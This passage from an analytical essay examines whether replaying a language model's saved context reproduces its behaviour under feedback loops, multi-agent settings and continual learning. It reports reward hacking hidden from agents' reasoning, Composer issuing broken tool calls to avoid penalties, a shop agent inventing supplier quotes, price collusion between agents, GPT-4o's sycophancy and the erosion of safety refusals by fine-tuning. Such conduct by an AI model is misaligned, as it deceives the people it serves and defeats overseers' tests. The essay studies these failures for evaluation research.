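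Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet experiment with four models and measured how often toxicity rose over successive rounds. With no trend, it should rise in about half of the runs. It rose in 55% of runs for GPT-3.5, 69% for Qwen2.5-72B, 76% for GPT-4 and 85% for Llama-3.1-405B. The GPT-3.5 figure is close to chance, although a test on the average trend was still statistically significant. The GPT-4 figure fell to 37% when they had the model list safety constraints before writing and then choose among several drafts.

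These models are old, and GPT-3.5 scored the engagement in place of a real audience. The experiment shows what a model does when feedback favours provocative tweets, but not how strongly real readers would favour them, which is again the difference between $q$ and $s$.

Later work finds the same weakness in newer models. *COBALT* (2026) gave models faulty test cases as feedback on their code, and even the latest models it tested changed correct programs in a considerable number of cases. The customer-service agent described earlier, whose safety collapsed after one high rating for a refund, is a similar case, except that it received the feedback through a memory store.

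*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies how reward hacks spread between coding agents that interact. In its experiments, some agents submitted code containing a hack but omitted it from their reasoning or presented it there as legitimate.

### Other agents and shared resources

When an agent publishes a price, competitors' agents can read it and respond. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit. The agents could not message each other, but they matched prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

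Whether prices stay high depends on who else is in the market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could keep prices above the competitive level against copies of themselves if they saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set a price every round. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing only occasionally drifted towards the competitive price. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of language models colluded readily, but a model paired with a simple trial-and-error learning algorithm did not. Testing an agent's pricing against a copy of itself may therefore reveal little about its prices against a different rival.

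Agents can also share state without a market. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated agents had been sharing a message board, which holds state outside any single agent's context.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving several people with a team in which each person had their own agent. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent finished jobs worth 64% of the best possible total. A team of Opus 5 agents reached 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't.

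In another setting, assistants placed a group food order or booking, and one user had a special request, such as wanting only a side dish. In 94% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, the request had been sent to the agent that completed the order. But it was in that agent's context when it placed the order in only 47% to 67% of cases, because messages could wait unread while the agent worked. The order matched the request 56% to 68% of the time when the request was in the context, and 19% to 36% when it wasn't.

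A replay can't show why an order was wrong if the cause was a message the agent hadn't read. The saved context is complete and the replay reproduces the model's choice correctly, but the message isn't in the tokens. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73% of the cases, compared with 46% in reruns without the rule.

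### Choice and consequence

When the shop agent writes the false quote, nothing that happens to the email afterwards can change the probability with which the model wrote it. Side effects can therefore seem irrelevant to judging a model. A tester can have the mail tool save the email but report it as sent, and still count the lie without any supplier receiving it. Anthropic's study of tool calls supports this from the provider's side, since Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered were real or simulated. If the tokens are the same in both cases, the model's output probabilities are the same too.

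The opposite view is that harm in long deployments comes from the loop, so tests of single contexts can't show it. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) provides unusually clean evidence for this. Nine agents each had one job left and one chance to send it to either of two servers. The larger server could take six jobs and the smaller could take two, so the group could finish eight at most. The agents couldn't see each other's choices, and all had read that the larger server was working.

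The researchers added a random number to each prompt, without instructions for using it. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. Across groups, the two arrangements used the same set of prompts.

| Model | Numbers within a group | Requests to the larger server (of 216) | Average jobs finished (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Same | 160 | 5.12 |
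| GPT-6.1 Sol | Different | 158 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Same | 142 | 5.50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Different | 144 | 7.25 |

The agents' choices were almost identical in total whether they shared a number or had different ones, but the groups with different numbers finished about two more jobs. Sol agents that shared a number tended to choose alike. In 17 of 24 groups, every agent picked the larger server, and in the other seven most picked the smaller one. Testing one agent in one context could not have revealed the difference. The numbers didn't help every model. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, always chose the larger server.

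The same paper supports the first view. In 34 test conditions where choices varied, Ezaki and colleagues estimated how often agents made each choice and calculated how many jobs a group would finish if its agents chose independently. The predictions were off by an average of 0.056 jobs. So when the rules of the environment are known, as with the servers' one-line rules, measurements of single contexts and some arithmetic can predict the group's result. This method can't be applied to Brightwell because nobody can write down its rules.

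Another reason to look beyond the context is that it may not show whether an action helped or hurt. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent repeatedly improve a product for simulated users whose reactions it couldn't see. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of them brought no measured gain or made things worse. A separate judge that read the full product text and every change did little better, and 44% of the rounds it accepted were regressions. The judge made no false acceptances on a task where the text itself showed whether the work had succeeded. This was a small pilot, but a judge that reads only transcripts of the shop agent's work would likewise miss a supplier who quietly stops offering discounts.

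Some failures in a group of agents are visible in a single agent's context, so the second view goes too far if it treats them all as invisible there. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' settings, agents had to book urgent patients into a full clinic. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams sometimes failed to book the patient. In 57% of those failures, the agent in charge had all the facts by its last action, so a replay of its context would probably show the failure. Better instructions to each agent raised the teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% of a single Opus 5 agent serving everyone.

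*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) treats the model as a fixed policy over contexts and attributes adaptation and long-run coherence to the harness. This leaves out how strongly the model responds to the results of its actions. In the shop example, if the agent invented a quote 2% of the time even after a successful lie, $q$ would equal $p$, and the rate would stay at 2% however gullible Brightwell was.

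A tester can measure that response without knowing anything about Brightwell by using two contexts that differ only in how the supplier answered the last false quote. A thousand replays of each would cost about $60 in cached input at the price given earlier. If the two rates are close, the loop can't add much, at least over one round. If they are as far apart as 2% and 90%, the tester should run the whole loop with simulated suppliers ranging from gullible to suspicious, and report the range of results. The shop's owner might then want to read the agent's emails to suppliers before they go out.

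## Models whose weights or internal memory change in use

The calculations for the mug orders assumed that the shop agent's weights stay the same between orders. After a successful lie, the agent invents more quotes only because the discount is still in its context. With an empty context, the rate of invented quotes returns to 2%. But if the provider trains the model on session outcomes and counts a cheaper order as a success, invented quotes could become more likely in every context, including those of shops that have never dealt with Brightwell.

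Continual learning is any change to a model's weights or internal memory that comes from its use. It removes the premise that the weights are fixed, so the state becomes a pair, the current weights $\theta_t$ and the current context $c_t$:

$$y_t \sim p_{\theta_t}(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, d_t).$$

Here $y_t$ is the reply, $U$ is the update rule and $d_t$ is the data that the update reads. For a frozen model, $U$ returns the weights unchanged and only the context varies. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) also write the state of their self-training system as $(C, \theta)$, and note that the model observes only $C$. A tester who has only the context cannot observe $\theta$ either.

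The replay claim still holds for the pair. The difficulty is getting the right weights, and it depends on what the update reads:

| What happens | What the update reads | What a tester needs besides the window |
|---|---|---|
| The provider releases new weights under an old name | Whatever the provider trains on | The exact version |
| The provider retrains every few hours on feedback | Many users' sessions | A snapshot of the weights that served the call |
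| The model adapts to one user or task | That user's or task's data | A snapshot, or the starting weights and every update in order |
| The model updates an internal memory as it reads | This session's tokens | All the tokens since the last reset |

A weight snapshot is a saved copy of the weights at one moment.

### New weights under an old name

In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT, all under the same name. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began rolling it out on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

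A user who sent ChatGPT the same message every day that week could have reached the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different system prompt, and then the old weights again. If a tester had saved every token of a Saturday conversation and replayed it on Wednesday, the less flattering model would have replied.

Part of this change came from use, because the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings affected the weights through an ordinary release, so this was very slow continual learning.

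OpenAI released the new version after offline evaluations and A/B tests with a small number of users generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. Replaying old conversations through the new weights would have exposed the problem only if someone had scored the replies for flattery.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, proposes a simple measure of how much an update changes behaviour:

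$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x}\,[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,],$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the kind of outcome that version $t$ gives for request $x$, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. As the paper acknowledges, the measure misses a change in the content of an answer. The GPT-4o update would probably have scored close to zero, because the model still answered and only the tone of the answers had changed.

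Sampling can also make two runs differ when the model has not been updated. If a model passes a given request to a person 40% of the time, its decisions will differ in 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of pairs of runs. A tester has to run the old version twice to measure this baseline before comparing its results with the new version's.

The replay claim holds again here if the exact model version is named and the provider still serves it. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives "GPT-4-0613" as a name that everybody understands to mean one model. The name "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT never identified one model in this way.

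### Retraining on many users' feedback

Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its models much more often. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company trains the model on which suggestions users accept or reject, and releases new versions throughout the day.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding agent:

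1. The current checkpoint (a saved set of weights) serves users, and software turns their reactions into reward signals across billions of tokens.
2. A training step uses those signals to adjust all the weights.
3. The new checkpoint goes through a set of evaluations that look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, it replaces the old checkpoint and starts collecting the next round of data.

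The cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

Jackson and colleagues find it fairly easy to simulate the computer on which a coding agent works, and much harder to simulate the person directing it. Training on real sessions avoids the error that comes from simulating the user, but users then get a model that differs from the one tested a few hours earlier.

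With a new checkpoint every five hours, the shop agent could use 144 sets of weights in 30 days. By day 30, earlier checkpoints would have generated nearly all of the agent's own turns. The shop's log could not reproduce any of these checkpoints, because each one depends on the reactions of thousands of other users. Rerunning the training would require all of those users' data in the right order and the same random draws, so saving a snapshot of each checkpoint is far simpler. The replay claim applies in full to each checkpoint, because it is an ordinary frozen model between updates. The provider can keep the snapshots, but an outside tester may lose access to a checkpoint within hours.

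Testing every checkpoint is expensive. At the prices used earlier, looking for a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 10,000 on one fixed context costs about $900 in input charges per checkpoint, or about $130,000 for 144 checkpoints. The alternative is to test a few checkpoints and limit how far the others can drift from them. If each update changes the probability of any behaviour, in any context, by at most $\gamma$, then $k$ updates change it by at most $k\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.001$, the limit after 144 updates is about 14 percentage points. The Oxford Martin initiative proposes such "drift bounds", with automatic re-evaluation when a model has moved too far from its tested state. Nobody yet has a good way to measure $\gamma$ over all contexts, and a 14-point limit is too loose to help with rare behaviours.

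If a service learns from its traffic, the tester's own replays can also become training data. Replaying the owner's question about the missing orders 30,000 times then gives the model 30,000 training examples for that question. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model evaluated continuously may learn to pass evaluations instead of becoming safer. To avoid this, the tester needs a copy of the model that doesn't learn.

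In production, Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The training process had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to issue a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed the second behavior by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward. Replaying a fixed set of old contexts through each new checkpoint should detect this kind of change quickly, because only the weights differ. The *RADE* measure would work here too, since the response changes from an edit to a question.

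Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so every attempted trick works like a bug report. This is plausible when the trick annoys the user, but the shop's owner would not complain about a false quote that saves them 50 cents a mug.

### Adapting to one user or one task

In the main experiment on Zweiger and colleagues' system, SEAL, the model Qwen2.5-7B read a short passage and wrote a list of its implications, called a self-edit. Software then trained the model on that list using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable weights and keeps the others fixed. The updated model answered questions about the passage without the passage in its context window. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for writing self-edits that led to better answers.

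| Training before the questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% |
| The model's own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| SEAL's self-edits | 47.0% |

Every row used the same kind of bare question as context, so the differences come from the weights. The gain was smaller when the model learned 200 passages in one training run, after which it answered 43.8% of the questions correctly.

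The model samples its self-edit, so the same passage can produce different edits and therefore different weights. A tester who has the passage and the starting weights can reproduce the range of models that might have resulted, but reproducing the actual one also takes the self-edit and its training settings. The order of the updates matters too. As Zweiger and colleagues trained SEAL on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. Researchers call the loss of old abilities through new training catastrophic forgetting, although SEAL's accuracy did not collapse completely.

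*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system modifies itself. A self-edit could therefore be a program that also rewrites the harness, and the log would then have to include that program and whatever it read. In practice, the paper limits self-edits to training data and settings, as SEAL does.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to personal agents. The system treats whatever follows each action as a training signal, including the user's corrections and repeated questions. If the shop's owner tells such an agent, "Don't order anything without asking me," the correction can change what the agent does next week in a session whose context doesn't contain it.

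If the harness had saved that instruction as a note, a tester could read it and delete it to see what difference it makes, but nobody can reliably find and remove a single lesson from a model's weights. The operator can go back to an earlier snapshot, but that also discards everything the agent has learned since. The snapshots are small if the system trains only a LoRA adapter. The news site Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares the memory one adapter needs to a short phone video, so an operator could easily save a copy after every update.

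### Models that learn while they read

A standard language model can attend to every token in its window, so the computation for each new token grows with the length of the text. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) built a model that attends to only the last 8,000 tokens. It stores older text in its weights through test-time training, which means training on the input while the model is in use.

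Let $W$ be the weights that can change, and let $\ell_t(W)$ be the model's surprise at token $t$ (the negative logarithm of its probability). The process runs as follows:

1. The model reads a block of 1,000 tokens and predicts each token from the ones before it.
2. Software computes the gradient $\nabla \ell_t$ for each token, which is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the surprise fastest.
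3. It averages the gradients over the block and moves the weights a small step the opposite way:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}} - \eta\, \bar g,$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient, computed with the old weights, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The text just read, and text like it, becomes a little more probable.

4. The model reads the next block with the new weights. When it writes a reply, it makes the same kind of update each time its own output fills a block.

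Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change. The researchers also trained the starting weights so that the model predicts well after such updates, unlike a model trained in the usual way. The model would make about 150 updates over the shop agent's 150,000 tokens, and at the end its window would cover about 5% of the text.

A tiny made-up model shows what this does to the replay claim. Tandon and colleagues explain their method with a similar toy case. The model has two tokens, a and b, and a window of one token. It has two adjustable numbers, $w_a$ and $w_b$, and gives b the probability $\sigma(w_a) = 1/(1+e^{-w_a})$ after an a, and $\sigma(w_b)$ after a b. Both numbers start at zero, so every probability is 50%. When the token after an a arrives, the update is

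$$w_a \leftarrow w_a - \eta\,(\sigma(w_a) - y),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the token was b and 0 if it was a. The rule for $w_b$ is the same, and the step size $\eta$ is 2. Two copies of the model read different texts:

| | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Text read | a b a | b a a |
| Window at the end | a | a |
| $w_a$ at the end | 0 − 2(0.5 − 1) = 1 | 0 − 2(0.5 − 0) = −1 |
| Probability that b comes next | 73% | 27% |

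The copies began with identical weights and now have identical windows, but one predicts b and the other predicts a. A tester who types only the window into a fresh copy gets 50%, which is wrong for both. To get the right answer, the tester can either feed the fresh copy all three tokens or save $w_a$ and $w_b$ and restore them with the window. The three tokens are enough because the updates depend on nothing else.

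For the shop, a tester can still write an invented history, but the model must read all of it from the same starting weights, and the updates must fall at the same places. If one word early in the text takes two tokens instead of one, every later block boundary moves by a token and each update averages over slightly different text. That probably matters little, but rounding may matter more than it does for a frozen model, because each update starts from the result of the last one. A snapshot of the part of the model that changes avoids both problems. That part holds 88 million numbers in the 760-million-weight version.

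The weights don't keep an exact record of what the model read. Tandon and colleagues hid a pass key in texts of different lengths and asked their model for it. The model found the key every time in 8,000 tokens, 46% of the time in 16,000 and 6% of the time in 128,000, where a standard model scored 99%. These rates are close to the chance that the key was in the last 8,000 tokens. But the model predicted ordinary text as well as a standard one at 128,000 tokens. Older text therefore seems to influence the model generally but leave few details it can retrieve, so a tester couldn't recover a missing history by questioning the model about it.

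*Titans* (2025) adds a separate memory network whose weights change as the model reads. More surprising input changes the weights more, and a decay gradually erases old material. According to the essay *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, a fine-tuned Titans model answered over 90% of questions correctly when the relevant facts were scattered across a million tokens.

Recurrent models change an internal state instead of their weights. At each token they compute

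$$h_t = F_\theta(h_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $h_t$ is a block of numbers of fixed size that summarises everything read so far. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet are recurrent designs, and the large models Nemotron-H and Kimi Linear combine them with attention over a window. The rule for replays is the same as for test-time training. The tester needs all the tokens since $h$ was last blank, or a copy of $h$.

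The replay claim holds for an ordinary commercial service, as it does for a standard model, if every request resends the whole history and the model starts from a blank state. The context then contains everything that shaped $h$. The claim fails if the service keeps $h$ between requests and drops the old tokens. Clearing $h$ removes the effect completely. *ATLAS* (2025), a paper on a similar memory, says that typically nothing learned this way carries over to a new context, and for that reason prefers the term "test time memorization" to "test time training".

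### How safety behaviour moves

An update changes the same weights that store refusals and other safety behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that training on harmless data can unintentionally weaken this behaviour. In *SafeAnchor* (2026), researchers used standard LoRA to adapt Llama-2-7B-Chat to one new subject area after another, and its safety score fell from 91.4 to 43.6. The final score was between 40.5 and 44.9 whatever the order of the subjects. Their method, which protects the parts of the model that matter for safety, kept the score at 85.2 and lowered performance on the new subjects by only 1.3 points.

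With a weaker protective method, the damage built up over three updates, as the score fell from 91.4 to 84.1, then 76.2, then 67.4. A test after the first update would have found a modest loss and given little warning of how low the score would be after the third. Llama-2 is an old and small model, however, and a company that tests each checkpoint before release would presumably notice a fall of 48 points. A fall of half a point per update would be harder to notice and would add up to the same loss after about a hundred updates.

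Models that train on their own output show the same pattern. Shao and colleagues, whose experiments with saved strategies appear earlier, also compared models before and after this kind of training. Safety declined in every model and fell further with each round. One agent that had avoided clicking on phishing sites lost that caution completely after the training.

Even an update that lasts for a single request can weaken refusals. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) updated open models on the plain text of each harmful request before the models answered it, then reset the weights. The share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply in ten tries rose from 4% to 17% on average, though it barely changed for the largest models. When an attacker chose the training data, the share rose above 90% on average, and the largest models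 were vulnerable too.

How much a model's internal representations drift seems to depend on where the learning happens. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, taught a 48-layer model seven tasks in a row and measured this drift. When LoRA updates changed the model itself, the drift kept growing with each task. When the updates went only into a separate memory table that the model reads from, the drift reached 25% after the first task and stayed there. Wu measured forgetting of tasks, not safety, so it's still a guess that refusals would survive better under the second method. The result does support another of the Oxford Martin initiative's proposals, to separate the parts of a model that learn from the parts that hold its safety behaviour.

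An agent's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) found new safety failures in agents that rewrote only their own instruction files, memory and tools.

### Which deployed systems learn in use

The weights of the best-known assistants don't change in response to a conversation. The Oxford Martin initiative wrote in January 2026 that Claude and OpenAI's models learn nothing while they talk to users, but added that companies reveal little about how often they replace their models. The publication Transformer explains that Claude's apparent memory of a user comes from a separate database, and that praising a model during a chat doesn't change its weights. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* and the legal site Lawfare also report that frontier models can't learn during use.

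Frozen models still learn from users' feedback, but only in the next release, as GPT-4o did from thumbs-up ratings. Cursor's Tab and Composer are the clearest cases of deployed models that learn from use within hours, though they learn only between checkpoints, not during a conversation. SEAL, OpenClaw-RL, Titans and Tandon's model are research systems.

Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes Engram, a start-up whose founders aim to put a team's knowledge into the weights of a continuously trained model. The model would then contain the kind of knowledge about a company that a long-serving employee has. The plan itself does not show that the approach works.

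### Will weights stay frozen?

One argument for keeping weights frozen is that written notes may be good enough. *When Memories Get Good*, a 2026 essay, predicts that models will use written memories and long contexts increasingly well over 2026 and 2027, partly because companies already train for this. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, similarly argues in Transformer's article that larger systems will do something indistinguishable from human learning without any new method.

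Trust is another obstacle. A public model that learned from every conversation would also learn from users who want to corrupt it. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists what a company would need before letting a deployed model routinely change itself, including protection against poisoned data and ways to audit and undo changes. Keeping notes takes fewer resources, and people can read and delete them.

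Frozen weights are also cheaper to serve, because a provider can process many users' requests together with one shared set of weights. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* points out that giving each user a separate memory state would prevent this, unless somebody finds a new way to combine the requests.

The argument for letting models change in use rests on the limits of frozen ones. A coding assistant trained in January doesn't know a library released in March, and it can repeat a mistake that its user has corrected many times. Notes help only if they reach the context, which has limited space. The publication Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Google's Nested Learning, a successor to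 Titans, updates parts of the network at different speeds. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought it probably just made a model forget a little less. In October 2026 Wu still described interference between stored tasks as an unsolved problem.

The two sides disagree mostly about learning specific to one user or session. Pooled retraining like Cursor's avoids the main objections because everyone still shares one set of weights, so serving costs stay the same, and the provider can test each checkpoint and go back to the previous one. Gradient Flow guesses that weight updates will first take hold in high-volume, valuable work with clear feedback, which describes Cursor's business well. Frozen weights will therefore probably remain normal within a single call, while the time between versions shrinks from months to days or hours at some companies. A customer of such a company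 who saved every token of a call might still be unable to rerun it the next day, unless the provider had kept the checkpoint and was willing to serve it.
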